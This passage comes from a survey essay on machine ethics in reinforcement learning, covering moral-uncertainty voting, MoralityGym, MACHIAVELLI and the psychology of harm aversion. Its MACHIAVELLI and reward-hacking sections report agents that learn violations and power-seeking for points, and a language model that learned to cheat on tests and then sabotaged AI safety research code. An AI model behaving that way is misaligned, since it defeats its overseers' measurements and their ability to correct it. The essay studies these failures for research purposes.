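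Variance voting doesn't allow such tactics. The program calculates the votes from each theory's values, using

vote for a = the sum over theories of Cᵢ × (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ) / σᵢ

where Qᵢ(s, a) is the value of action a by theory i, μᵢ is the theory's average over the actions available, and σᵢ measures how far its values typically spread across the situations the agent meets.

If the trolley problem is treated as a single choice in which X is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 10, the utilitarian values have a spread of about 2.6 and the deontological values a spread of 0.5. With equal credences, the agent diverts the trolley if (X − 1)/2.6 is greater than 1/0.5, which happens when X is above about 6.2. Multiplying the deontological scores by ten also multiplies their spread by ten, so the result stays the same.

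Ecoffet and Lehman trained agents in four small gridworlds, simulated worlds made of squares. The first is the classic trolley problem. In the second, the agent can push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people, or do nothing. In the third, the agent has to lie to a guard before it can push the man. The fourth adds a "doomsday" action that both theories rank far below every other action.

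| Gridworld | Nash voting | Variance voting |
|---|---|---|
| Classic | The theory with the higher credence wins, however many people are at risk | Diverts more readily as more people are at risk |
| Push, divert or do nothing | Pushes or does nothing, and never diverts | Diverts when the credences are close |
| Guard | Lies and pushes, or does neither | Lies and pushes, or does neither |
| Doomsday | Ignores the extra option | Often does nothing where it would otherwise have diverted |

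Nash voting ignores the stakes in the classic problem because each voting agent spends its whole budget on its favourite action, even when its preference is slight. This also prevents compromise. When many people are at risk, diverting the trolley towards two people ranks second under both theories, but neither agent has a reason to vote for it. When Ecoffet and Lehman gave the agents two trolley problems in a row, with the second unknown in advance, the agents saved some of their budget if little was at stake in the first.

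Variance voting fails in the doomsday world. In the simplified version of the problem, adding the doomsday action raises the utilitarian spread from 2.6 to about 140 and the deontological spread from 0.5 to about 4.5. The agent would never choose doomsday, but it now diverts the trolley only if X is above about 32, because most of the utilitarian vote goes against doomsday, which neither theory supports.

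Ordinary Q-learning would go wrong in the guard world because its update assumes that the agent will take the best next action, which for the utilitarian theory is pushing the man. This makes the utilitarian vote for lying too strong. The agent lies to the guard, but the deontological theory wins the next vote and the agent doesn't push the man. Each theory ranks some other available outcome above this one. Ecoffet and Lehman avoid the problem by valuing each action according to what the combined policy will actually do next.

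Each method has a drawback. Expected choiceworthiness depends on the units each theory uses. Ecoffet and Lehman prove that variance voting is Pareto efficient, but irrelevant alternatives can change its result. They suspect, without proof, that Nash voting resists irrelevant alternatives but is not Pareto efficient. Choosing a theory at random, with probability equal to its credence, is not subject to Arrow's theorem. But if a theory with a credence of 0.1% favours some disastrous act, an agent that draws a new theory for every decision has a 63% chance of committing that act within 1,000 decisions.

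The outcome of a vote between moral theories can also depend on how the designer counts the theories. Suppose utilitarianism has a credence of 0.6 and deontology 0.4, each theory's voting budget equals its credence, and a vote's strength is the square root of the budget used on it. Utilitarianism wins by 0.77 to 0.63. If a philosopher then divides deontology into two variants that agree about this case, with a credence of 0.2 each, their votes add up to 0.89 and they win. Ecoffet and Lehman avoid this problem by giving every theory the same budget and multiplying the votes by credence afterwards.

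These experiments show how the voting rules work but are weaker evidence of how well the rules would work elsewhere. The worlds are tiny, the preferences were written by hand, and each result comes from one training run. Nash voting was often unstable, and when it was, the researchers showed the stage of training that seemed to best represent the equilibrium.

### A language model as the judge

Writing a choiceworthiness function for every theory takes a lot of work, so *AMULED* (Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan, 2026) uses a language model instead. Other researchers train language models on moral rewards, but here the model only judges the actions of a separate RL agent. The researchers prompt it to rate every available action on a scale of 0 to 1 from each of five points of view: consequentialist, deontological, virtue ethics, care ethics and social justice.

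The agent first learns its task without any moral feedback. In a second round of training, its reward is the combined rating of its action, minus a penalty for moving away from the policy it has already learned. The penalty is meant to stop the agent from forgetting the task.

To combine the ratings, Dubey and colleagues borrow a method that engineers use to merge readings from several sensors. It first measures how far two sets of ratings, m₁ and m₂, disagree:

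H((m₁ + m₂)/2) − ½H(m₁) − ½H(m₂)

where H is entropy, a measure of how evenly a set of ratings is spread. Two sets that favour different actions with certainty have a disagreement of 1 bit, and identical sets have none. Ratings that conflict with the others receive less weight. Dempster's rule, from the mathematics of evidence, then merges them. In the simplest case it multiplies the ratings and rescales them to add up to 1, so two ratings of 0.8 for the same action become 0.94.

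Both steps make sense for thermometers. If four show 20 degrees and one shows 50, the fifth is probably broken. But a moral theory that disagrees with four others may still be the right one, and reducing its weight for disagreeing assumes otherwise. Dempster's rule also treats the sources as independent, whereas these five sets of ratings come from one language model.

Dubey and colleagues tested the system on two tasks from Wu and Lin's *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017). In the first, a robot crosses a grid to fetch milk. It should pass through the squares of five crying babies, which calms them, and avoid the squares of six sleeping babies. In the second, a car on a five-lane road should avoid collisions, change lanes rarely and drive through the positions of grandmothers trapped in traffic to rescue them. The table gives averages from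 50 runs.

| Source of the moral reward | Crying babies calmed | Sleeping babies woken | Collisions | Grandmothers rescued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 3.8 | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Written by hand | 5.0 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 19.1 |
| Synthetic "human" feedback | 3.0 | 1.5 | 4.1 | 9.8 |
| AMULED | 4.9 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 13.6 |
| Five viewpoints, majority vote | 4.7 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 13.5 |
| Care ethics alone | 5.0 | 0.6 | 3.5 | 12.0 |
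| Consequentialism alone | 4.6 | 0.9 | 8.7 | 6.9 |

AMULED beat the "human" feedback on all four of these measures, but that feedback came from a program that followed fixed ethical rules with some randomness. A hand-written reward did best in the milk task. In the driving task it produced many rescues and many collisions, though Dubey and colleagues describe only one such reward, worth 400 points per rescue, and a smaller bonus might have worked better.

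The case for the sensor method is also weaker than Dubey and colleagues suggest. A simple majority vote among the five viewpoints did about as well, with no statistically significant difference on any measure in the table, and needed fewer lane changes. In the milk task, care ethics alone did as well as all five viewpoints combined.

It is also doubtful that the ratings reflect the moral theories. Consequentialism should favour rescues, but the consequentialist prompt produced fewer rescues than any other viewpoint and more than four times as many collisions as AMULED. Dubey and colleagues found that the language model, GPT-4o-mini, sometimes identified a sleeping baby to the right, classed waking it as wrong, and still recommended going right because the milk was that way, even when going up was just as short. Replacing it with a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, raised collisions from 2.0 to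 16.1. Engineers who use a language model as a moral judge therefore have to test whether it interprets situations correctly, as well as testing its ethics.

### Whether people reward what is right

The main objection to all these methods is that what people do or approve of isn't always right. Awad, Levine and colleagues, in *Computational ethics*, distinguish descriptive ethics, the study of people's actual moral beliefs and behaviour, from normative ethics, the study of what is right. They imagine a program that learns from records of how hospitals shared out scarce beds and ventilators. It might uncover criteria that the clinicians didn't know they were using, and people would have to decide whether those criteria were sound or prejudiced. Knoks and Slavkovik complain that engineers usually let people train an agent without asking whether the information those people provide is suitable.

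Errors in demonstrations can cancel out, but only if they differ from one person to the next. The random moves in the Pac-Man demonstrations, for example, didn't prevent the program from learning to spare ghosts. But if everyone who crosses the bridge leaves less room for beggars than for other people, the program will learn to give beggars less weight, and more demonstrations will only reinforce this.

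Agents can also do better than the people they learn from. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach* reports agents that outperformed the human policies at good deeds, such as saving people, because they learned thorough plans. Learning better plans helps an agent meet a standard but doesn't correct a standard that is wrong.

Awad and colleagues give a better answer by treating what people say as a starting point. They propose a computational version of reflective equilibrium, a method in which philosophers adjust general principles and judgments about cases until the two fit together. Suppose a program for allocating donated kidneys favours patients in good general health, which seems reasonable, but tests show that this disadvantages poorer patients, who more often have other illnesses. The designers then revise the principle and test it again. The method is harder to apply to deep RL, because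 a reward stored in a network has no written principle to revise.

Defenders of learning can also point out that every method relies on somebody's judgment. An engineer who sets the harm weight at 100 is in effect a single rater. Asking a thousand people at least reduces the chance that one person's blind spot determines the result.

Those thousand people will disagree, and averaging their answers hides the disagreement. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest grouping demonstrations by the person who gave them. A designer could then treat each group's standard as a separate theory and combine the theories by voting. This would preserve the disagreement between raters who put rescue first and raters who forbid pushing, but the designer would have to give each group's theory a credence. Ecoffet and Lehman mention surveys as one way to set credences, but a credence is supposed to measure how likely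 a view is to be true, not how popular it is. Finding that 90% of a town thinks a robot may brush past beggars to save time would be weak evidence that this is permissible.

Asking first doesn't solve this problem either. One question is enough in Cake or Death because Abel and colleagues stipulate that the answer is correct, but a robot at the bridge could ask two passers-by and get different answers.

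## What trained agents do when harms conflict

Training may not produce an agent that follows the moral standard its designers chose, so they have to check what the trained agent does, especially when every option harms someone. Because they can't endanger real people in these tests, they mostly use simulated dilemmas and games.

### Trolley problems on a grid

MoralityGym, by Rosen and colleagues, is a standard set of 98 dilemmas that researchers can use to compare training methods. Each dilemma takes place on a grid crossed by railway tracks. The agent can move in four directions, stay where it is, or interact with whatever is beside it. Interacting with a lever switches the track, and interacting with a person, animal or robot pushes them one square away. A trolley runs along the track and hits anyone in its path. The agent earns 100 points for reaching a goal square and receives a small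 penalty for every step it takes.

The simplest dilemma has one trolley and one lever, and the harder ones have several of each. In some, the agent has to choose between its own safety and other people's. Rosen and colleagues score the agents against four rankings of norms:

- Utility: minimise the number of humans harmed, then animals, then robots.
- Utility with agent harm: the same, but the agent's own safety ranks between animals and other robots.
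- Dual process: avoid personally harming a human, then minimise the number of humans harmed, then apply the same pair of norms to animals and to robots. The ranking draws on a psychological theory that people react differently to causing harm directly and to counting its victims.
- Dual process with agent harm: the same, but the agent's own safety ranks just above the number of robots harmed.

The experiment compared five agents. One acted at random. Another learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common deep RL method that changes the policy in small steps, and received only the task reward. A "shaped" PPO agent also lost 50 points for each unit of moral cost, which the program calculates from the ranked norms. The last two agents had a cap on moral cost. PPO-Lagrangian enforces the cap with an adjustable multiplier, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO) chooses each update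 so that the policy should stay within the cap.

Rosen and colleagues trained most agents for a million steps and repeated each experiment with three random seeds. The table gives some of the scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Dilemma | Ranking | Shaped PPO | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | Plain PPO | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divert the trolley or not | Utility | 0.935 | 0.890 | 0.024 | 0.037 | 0.297 |
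| A more complex layout with levers | Utility | 0.786 | 0.470 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.051 |
| Push, divert or do nothing | Dual process | 0.931 | 0.704 | 0.347 | 0.413 | 0.467 |
| The same, with self-sacrifice possible | Dual process with agent harm | 0.996 | 0.849 | 0.625 | 0.192 | 0.955 |

Shaped PPO had the highest score in all 14 combinations of dilemma and ranking that Rosen and colleagues report. Plain PPO scored below random action in 12 of them. This makes sense because plain PPO learns to go straight to the goal and gets no reward for pulling a lever, while an agent moving at random sometimes pulls one by accident. Plain PPO did protect itself well, since its reward covered its own safety but no one else's.

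The random agent's score of 0.955 in the self-sacrifice task, higher than CPO's 0.849, is harder to explain. The top norm there forbids only personal harm, and an agent that moves at random may rarely push anyone into danger. But the random agent also scored 0.797 in the same task under the utility ranking with agent harm, which has no norm against pushing, so random movement seems to spare most of the humans in this layout.

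Scores on individual norms show that two agents with the same norm ranking can settle a conflict differently. Under the dual-process ranking, shaped PPO scored perfectly on not personally harming humans, while CPO scored nearly perfectly on limiting the number of humans harmed. Pushing causes the fewest deaths in the push-or-divert dilemma, so CPO may have been breaking the higher-ranked norm against personal harm to satisfy the lower-ranked one.

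### Why a fixed penalty beat the caps

Shaped PPO may have done better than the two methods with caps because Rosen and colleagues set the cap on moral cost at zero, though they don't explain the result themselves. In most trolley dilemmas someone gets hurt whatever the agent does, so no policy can meet that cap. A fixed penalty still works, because three deaths lower the reward less than five do.

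The multiplier in PPO-Lagrangian also started at 0.001, so the agent at first trained on almost the same reward as plain PPO, and the multiplier had to rise before harm made much difference. PPO-Lagrangian scored the same as plain PPO in four of the 14 combinations and lower in six, which suggests that the cap often had little useful effect.

Rosen and colleagues also trained the two PPO agents with one code library and the two capped agents with another, using different settings, so part of the gap may come from the software. This makes the results weak evidence that penalties work better than caps in general. A fairer comparison would set each cap at the lowest cost that any policy can achieve in that dilemma, but the researchers would have to solve the dilemma first to find that value.

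Shaped PPO also benefited from a penalty that used the same norms and weights as the final score. Its results show that PPO can learn to raise a moral score when that score is part of its reward, but not that the agent would follow the same ranking in a dilemma it hadn't trained on.

### Two deaths that barely change the score

With weights of 200 for avoiding personal harm and 1 for minimising deaths, saving two people in the push-or-divert dilemma raises the score by only 0.002. An agent that pushes the bystander once in every hundred runs and otherwise diverts the trolley scores about 0.987. An agent that always does nothing scores higher, at 0.995, even though five people die per run instead of about three. That order is right if avoiding personal harm strictly outranks minimising deaths. But Rosen and colleagues estimate scores from 100 runs by default, so a single accidental push lowers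 the score five times as much as diverting the trolley in every run raises it.

The same weights can affect training. Rosen and colleagues say they normalised the moral cost in a similar way to the score. If this means they rescaled it to run from 0 to 1, the two extra deaths add only 0.4/201, or about 0.002, to the moral cost. With a penalty of 50 points per unit, saving two people is worth just under 0.1 points. The paper gives the penalty for each step as 1 point in one place and 0.1 in another. Even at 0.1, an agent that had learned this reward perfectly would not take one extra step to pull the lever.

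If the cost wasn't rescaled, saving the two people is worth 20 points and the problem disappears. Either way, a designer who uses weights to rank norms strictly should check how many steps or minutes the lowest norm is worth, because weights that make the top norm dominant can leave the lower ones too small to outweigh the task.

### Reward and misconduct in text games

Trolley dilemmas present the agent with one choice that is obviously a moral one. In longer tasks, an agent can make hundreds of choices, and the harmful ones may be rewarded. Pan, Chan and colleagues built the MACHIAVELLI benchmark in 2023 to study this in 134 text games. In each game, the player reads a scene and picks one of several actions. Labels on the actions record lying, stealing, killing and other violations, as well as gains in power, such as money or social influence. The agent doesn't see these labels and earns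 points only for reaching the game's goals.

Pan and colleagues found that agents trained to maximise points tended to behave in "Machiavellian" ways. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, repeated the test on ten of the games. They trained a separate Q-learning agent on each game for 50,000 steps and compared several ways of restraining it. The table gives points as a percentage of those available, and violations and power-seeking relative to a random player, set at 100.

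| Agent | Points | Violations | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7 | 162 | 164 |
| Trained with an "artificial conscience" | 27.7 | 106 | 106 |
| Restrained after training, half strength | 15.6 | 100 | 96 |
| Restrained after training, full strength | 11.9 | 95 | 88 |
| Language model | 12.8 | 104 | 101 |
| Language model told to be ethical | 12.4 | 97 | 99 |

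The agent trained for points scored more than twice as many as the random player and committed 62% more violations. Its training did not reward violations themselves, so it must have learned that they earned points or accompanied actions that did. Part of the increase may also come from progress in the game, because the benchmark totals violations over a whole playthrough and a better player may reach more scenes where it can commit them.

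The artificial conscience from Pan and colleagues uses a language model trained to recognise harmful actions. The model rates each of the agent's actions during training, and if the rating is above a threshold, the program subtracts a penalty from the action's value. In the ten games, this removed most of the extra violations and lowered the agent's score by only 2 points, so much of the misconduct wasn't needed to win.

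Mujtaba and colleagues wanted a method that would work on an agent somebody had already trained. They trained classifiers to recognise particular violations, then mixed the classifiers' choices with the agent's:

new probability = (1 − α) × agent's probability + α × classifiers' probability

Suppose the agent on its own would kill a guard with probability 0.8, and the classifiers assign that action a probability of 0.1. With α = 0.5, the agent kills the guard with probability 0.45. Unlike a filter, the mixture makes an action less likely without ruling it out.

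They conclude that their method beats the artificial conscience on ethical behaviour, and the difference is large for particular violations. An agent restrained at full strength from killing scored 50 for killing, while the agent with an artificial conscience scored 102. The restrained agent's total violations fell much less, and its game points dropped to the level of random play. At half strength, the method reduced violations by about 6 points compared with the artificial conscience but gave up 12 of its 28 game points. A designer who wants an agent that can still play the game would probably prefer the artificial conscience, unless retraining is impossible or one kind of harm matters far more than the others.

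Restraining one harm can also increase another. When Mujtaba and colleagues steered agents away from killing and physical harm, deception and spying tended to increase, probably because lying is often the alternative to killing in these games. Most people would accept that exchange, but a designer who looked only at the killing score would miss it. Used in reverse on agents with an artificial conscience, the same method brought deception and killing back almost to the level of the unrestrained agent.

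The language model in the table, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, committed far fewer violations than the agent trained for points, but it also won hardly more points than the random player. A low number of violations is weak evidence of an agent's ethics if the agent isn't competent enough to gain anything by misbehaving.

### Training a language model on moral rewards

Much stronger language models now act as agents, and RL is part of their training. The reward usually comes from people's comparisons of different answers, which leaves the moral standard implicit. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) instead wrote the standard into the reward and used that reward to train Gemma 2, a small language model with 2 billion parameters.

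The model played the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets nothing. The prompt showed these payoffs and the previous moves but called the actions "action1" and "action2", so that the model wouldn't simply repeat what it had read about the game. Tennant and colleagues compared four rewards:

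- the model's own points;
- a deontological reward, which subtracts 3 for defecting against an opponent who has just cooperated, and is otherwise zero;
- a utilitarian reward, equal to both players' points added together;
- the model's own points with the deontological penalty.

The main opponent played tit for tat, copying the model's previous move. After 1,000 rounds of training, the model rewarded for its own points defected nearly all the time. This isn't the best selfish strategy in a long game against tit for tat, where steady defection earns 1 point a turn and steady cooperation earns 3. The utilitarian reward led to mutual cooperation. With the deontological reward, the model almost never defected against a cooperator, and it also came to cooperate in general, although the reward didn't require that. The model rewarded for both its own points and following the deontological rule avoided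 defecting against cooperators but otherwise defected often.

Tennant and colleagues also trained a selfish model for 500 rounds and then switched to a moral reward. The model became more cooperative, but by the end of training it was still less cooperative than models given a moral reward from the start. In later tests, it played similarly to those models.

They then tested the models on four other games, with the new labels "action3" and "action4". The deontological model kept to its norm almost perfectly. The utilitarian model always cooperated, even in a game where mutual cooperation gives the players 2 points in total and mutual defection gives them 8. It seems to have learned to cooperate, which maximised the total in the game it trained on, rather than to maximise the total itself.

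Other tests suggest that the models had partly learned which label to choose. When Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2", the selfish model looked very moral because it still chose "action2", which now meant cooperating. The selfish model also looked more cooperative than the moral ones when the researchers reversed both the rows and the columns of the payoff table. The main test used new labels, but the lower number still meant cooperation, and Tennant and colleagues acknowledge that a model may have carried over the order.

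Still, a preference for one label can't fully explain the models' choices. The deontological model mostly defected after its opponent defected and cooperated after its opponent cooperated, so its choice depended on the situation. The models also behaved much the same when the prompt gave the payoffs in sentences instead of a table. When the prompt was about cleaning a shared flat and gave no payoffs, their choices were closer to random but still leaned in the direction of their training.

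*MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training and test games are too similar to prove that the moral strategy generalises, and that rewarding only the final choice ignores how the model reached it. The label tests support the first objection. Tennant and colleagues show that a short written reward can change how a language model treats others in a game, but they have much less evidence that the model learned a principle it would apply elsewhere.

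Agents can also be trained without RL. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes calculating the best moves under a formula for selfish or moral preferences, then training GPT-4o to imitate them. This is simpler than RL, but it only works if someone can calculate the best moves in advance.

Larger models are similarly inconsistent. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) reports tests of a range of language models in the prisoner's dilemma and in a game about contributing to a common fund, both framed by stories in which the selfish choice was morally wrong. No model acted morally throughout, and behaviour changed with the story, the opponent's moves and whether the agent's survival was at risk. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) cites earlier findings that a model's verdict on a dilemma often changes when researchers ask again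 or alter the wording slightly. A single answer is therefore poor evidence of how such an agent will act.

### Reward hacking

An agent hacks its reward when it gets a high reward in a way the designers didn't intend. For example, if a camera reports falls at the bridge, the delivery robot could learn to cross quickly whenever a lorry blocks the camera's view. Fewer falls would be recorded, but people would keep falling. Writing a moral principle into the reward doesn't protect against this, because the agent learns from the measurement, not the principle.

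An agent that learns to hack one reward may also misbehave in ways that were never rewarded. In November 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a language model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a test program report success without solving the problem. They then trained it by RL on tasks where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to behave badly in other tests, for example by cooperating with malicious requests and trying to sabotage code intended for AI safety research.

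Further training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversations, but some of the misconduct remained when it worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting was more effective. It still cheated, but the cheating led to less misconduct of other kinds. One explanation is that the model had learned from human writing that people who cheat tend to do other bad things too, and permission to cheat weakened that association.

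The researchers supplied the tricks and chose tasks where those tricks could work, so the study doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training. But it suggests that engineers should look for side effects well outside the task they are rewarding. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the agents in a real hacking incident seemed mainly motivated by finding out how their task was scored.

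### The dispute over dilemmas as tests

In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, LaCroix (2022) argues that researchers misuse trolley problems when they treat them as tests of whether a machine is ethical. A benchmark needs a set of cases and a measure of success. Success is easy to measure when a machine has to recognise pictures of apples, because people know which pictures show apples. But a moral dilemma has no agreed answer to compare with the machine's.

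LaCroix's main example is the Moral Machine, an online survey that collected almost 40 million answers about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. People tended to favour humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. One of the researchers behind the survey said it was only meant to describe people's preferences, but some of the same researchers soon proposed using the data to automate such decisions by a form of voting. LaCroix objects that a car which matches the survey is good at predicting what people say, which isn't the same as being ethical. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) calls this approach "highly pernicious" and adds that companies have commercial reasons to advertise a car as ethical, even if it always puts the passenger first.

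LaCroix also thinks that engineers have misunderstood what dilemmas are for. Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in 1967 in a discussion of abortion. Philosophers usually compare two cases that differ in one respect, such as diverting a trolley and pushing someone in front of it. If diverting seems permissible and pushing doesn't, a moral theory has to explain the difference or show that it is a mistake. Philosophers use the verdict on each case as evidence and may later reject it, whereas a benchmark fixes the verdict in advance.

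The best defence of MoralityGym is that it tests whether an agent follows a stated ranking of norms, rather than whether it matches survey answers, so someone who disagrees with the ranking can replace it. Rosen and colleagues also argue that trolley problems isolate moral distinctions that arise in driving and medicine, and that variations on a dilemma let researchers change one feature at a time. Philosophers use the cases in much the same way. LaCroix himself accepts that dilemmas have some proper uses in machine ethics.

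I think this defence works as long as people read the score as a measure of how closely an agent follows a chosen ranking, but it is weaker if they take a score of 0.996 to mean that the agent is ethical. Rosen and colleagues also justify their rankings partly by psychological findings about what people care about, so some of the gap between popular opinion and moral truth remains. They acknowledge that a strict ranking can't represent a tragic dilemma in which two norms have equal force.

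### What small worlds can show

A small simulated world is good for finding failures and their causes. If plain PPO lets people die on a grid because nothing in its reward discourages this, there is no reason to expect a larger network trained on the same reward to protect them. Researchers can also change one thing, such as the labels on two actions, and learn that an apparently moral agent was partly following the labels. In a real deployment, they would rarely be able to isolate one change like this.

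Success in a small world is less informative. A MoralityGym agent receives the position and type of each character, and the trolleys follow fixed paths, so it never has to judge whether someone in the water is drowning or how likely a person is to step aside. An agent that follows its ranking perfectly under these conditions could still fail at a real bridge by mistaking a crouching child for a suitcase.

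LaCroix describes a real failure of this sort. In 2018, a self-driving car in Tempe, Arizona, approached Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. The system kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a person or another object, and its software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The car hit and killed her. A better ranking of norms would not have helped, because the car never reliably identified her as a person.

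## How learning theory explains human aversion to harm

In the "switch" version of the trolley problem, a bystander can divert the trolley away from five workers and towards one. In the "push" version, the bystander can save the five only by pushing someone in front of it. Cushman (2013) reports that a large majority of people approve of diverting the trolley, but only a small minority approve of pushing.

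One explanation of this difference comes from reinforcement learning. It holds that people are reluctant to push, much as a trained robot avoids an action, because similar actions have led to bad results before.

### Greene's dual-process theory

The psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues had already explained the difference with two mental processes. One is slow, controlled reasoning about the number of lives, which favours saving the five in both versions. The other is a fast emotional aversion to hurting someone up close, which pushing triggers much more strongly than flipping the switch does. Pushing is the harder dilemma because the two processes favour different choices. MoralityGym's dual-process rankings draw on this theory.

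Cushman lists several kinds of evidence that more than one process produces moral judgments. People take longer to approve of sacrificing one person when they are doing a second mental task at the same time. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a brain region that helps bring emotion into decisions, are less likely to object to the sacrifice. A drug that raises serotonin makes people more likely to object. All three effects appear in cases like pushing but not in cases like the switch, which would be surprising if a single process produced both judgments.

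Cushman agrees that there are two processes but thinks that "emotion" and "reason" describe them badly. Knowing that five is more than one doesn't move people to act unless they care about the deaths, so the process behind saving the greater number must involve some feeling. The process behind the aversion to pushing must also take in information, or people would react to the switch in the same way. Ayars (2016) describes Cushman's alternative as a conflict between the value people place on an outcome (saving five lives) and the disvalue they place on an action (pushing a man off a bridge). Greene and Young (2020) also treat the values of actions and outcomes as central to moral thinking, and add that none of the brain systems involved has so far proved to be specifically moral.

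### Values for actions and values for outcomes

Cushman matched these two kinds of value to the two kinds of RL, and Crockett (2013) made a similar proposal in *Models of morality*. In model-free learning, a person stores a negative value for pushing people that comes from earlier experience and doesn't depend on what this particular push would achieve. In model-based choice, the person predicts the push's outcome and counts the deaths.

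There is good evidence that animals choose in both ways. In a standard experiment, researchers train a hungry rat to press a lever for food, feed it until it loses interest in food, and put it back with the lever. Under some conditions the rat keeps pressing, like the model-free delivery robot that kept crossing the bridge after its owners introduced a penalty for falls. Under other conditions the rat stops, as a model-based learner would.

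Recordings from monkeys' brains strengthen the parallel with Q-learning. In one set of experiments, monkeys received juice after a visual cue. At first, their dopamine neurons fired when the juice arrived. Once the monkeys had learned what the cue meant, the neurons fired at the cue and no longer at the juice. The correction term in Q-learning follows the same pattern. A fully expected reward produces no correction, while an unexpected sign of a coming reward produces one immediately. Brain imaging finds similar signals in people, including when the reward is social, such as approval for giving to charity. Cushman therefore sees every reason to expect the same mechanisms in moral decisions.

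The proposal also explains why most people think it is worse to poison someone than to withhold an antidote, although the victim dies either way. A stored value has to belong to an action, and someone who withholds an antidote may not do anything that has such a value.

An obvious difficulty is that hardly anyone has learned from experience what happens when they push a man in front of a trolley. Crockett answers that children learn from the tears and punishment that follow when they hit and push each other, and from their parents' warnings. People may also learn by watching others or by imagining an act's consequences. In this last case, the model-based system trains the model-free one, as in the Dyna family of RL algorithms, which update stored values from both simulated and real experience.

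### Working through the two cases

Suppose a child starts with a value of 0 for pushing people, and each push leads to a scolding worth −10. With a learning rate of 0.2, the value falls to −2 after the first push, −3.6 after the second, and about −9 after the tenth. Flipping switches has never led to anything bad, so its value stays at 0, as does the value of doing nothing.

Years later, the same person considers the trolley problem. The model-based system assigns each death a value of −1. Crockett describes models that add the values from the different systems, and in this example each system gets half the weight.

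| Option | Predicted deaths | Stored value of the action | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the switch | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Push the person | −1 | −9 | −5 |
| Do nothing | −5 | 0 | −2.5 |

In the models, flipping the switch has a higher value than doing nothing, and pushing has a lower value. The models turn these values into probabilities using the same kind of formula that predicts raters' preferences in RL from human feedback, with the values of acting and of doing nothing in place of the two scores. This gives an 88% chance of flipping the switch and an 8% chance of pushing.

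Under the same calculation, people could disagree if they weight the two systems differently. Someone who gives the model-based system 70% of the weight values pushing at −3.4 and doing nothing at −3.5, so they narrowly favour pushing. With equal weights, the two options are equally good when ten workers are in danger, and pushing is better when there are more. On this account, the aversion to pushing works like a harm weight rather than a constraint, because enough lives can always outweigh it.

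Crockett doesn't think two systems are enough, because people also distinguish between cases with the same physical action. In the "trapdoor" case, flipping a switch drops a large man onto the track, where his body stops the trolley. In the "side-track" case, flipping a switch diverts the trolley onto a track where the man is standing. People judge the trapdoor case more harshly, although both actions kill one person to save five.

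To explain this, Crockett adds a Pavlovian system, which produces fixed, reflex-like responses to good and bad prospects. One such response is to stop thinking about a course of events once it reaches something awful. Crockett calls this pruning, because it cuts branches from the tree of possible results that the model-based system searches. Suppose pruning halves the weight of everything on a branch from the first death onwards, and each life saved counts as +1 and each death as −1. On the side track, the man's death lies on a branch of its own, so flipping the switch is worth 5 − 0.5 = 4.5. With the trapdoor, the five survive only because the man dies, so pruning halves the weight of their lives too, and flipping the switch is worth 0.5 × (5 − 1) = 2.

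This explanation is ingenious, but Crockett built it to fit judgments psychologists had already recorded. The evidence she cites supports the other parts of her proposal. For example, stress shifts people from model-based to model-free choice, and it also makes them more likely to reject sacrificing one person to save five.

### Aversion to pretend harm

If people store negative values for harmful actions, they should dislike performing them even when nobody can get hurt. Cushman, Gray, Gaffey and Mendes tested this in 2012. Participants acted out harm without causing any, for instance by firing a fake gun at someone or banging a toy baby on a table. The researchers measured how much participants' peripheral blood vessels narrowed, which tends to accompany an aversive reaction.

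One comparison group in the experiment watched someone else perform the same actions, and the other performed harmless actions with similar movements. Blood vessels narrowed more in people who performed the pretend harm than in either comparison group. Those who only watched reacted no more strongly than those who performed harmless movements. As Cushman points out, both the people who performed the pretend harm and those who watched could imagine a real baby or a real bullet, so imagining the outcome doesn't explain why those who performed it reacted more strongly.

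This is good evidence that performing an action can be aversive apart from its expected results, but it doesn't show where the aversion came from. Model-free learning could produce this reaction in a person who had been scolded for hitting, but so could an inborn reflex against hitting anything that looks like a baby.

Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014) asked whether the same aversion affects people's judgments of others. Participants rated how upset they would feel in situations that separated action from outcome. One was stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife, which is a violent action that causes no injury. Another was seeing a footballer break his leg, where the viewer sees an injury but does nothing violent. Participants also judged what other people did in dilemmas such as the trolley problem. Aversion to the actions strongly predicted disapproval of sacrificing one person for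 many, even when two years passed between the two tasks. Aversion to the injuries predicted it weakly or not at all. These results are correlations, so a third factor, such as a strict upbringing, could explain both the ratings and the judgments.

### What people pay to prevent pain

Harm aversion involves more than disliking an action, because people also care how much pain results. *Modeling Morality in 3-D* describes how Crockett and colleagues measured this in 2014. A participant, the "Decider", chose between different amounts of money and different numbers of electric shocks. The shocks would go to the Decider on some trials and to an anonymous "Receiver" on others, but the money always went to the Decider.

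*Hypocritical blame is associated with reduced prosocial motivation* uses the same task and describes how researchers make the choices matter. They adjust the shocks to each participant's own pain scale, then tell participants that one randomly chosen trial will be carried out and that all decisions are anonymous.

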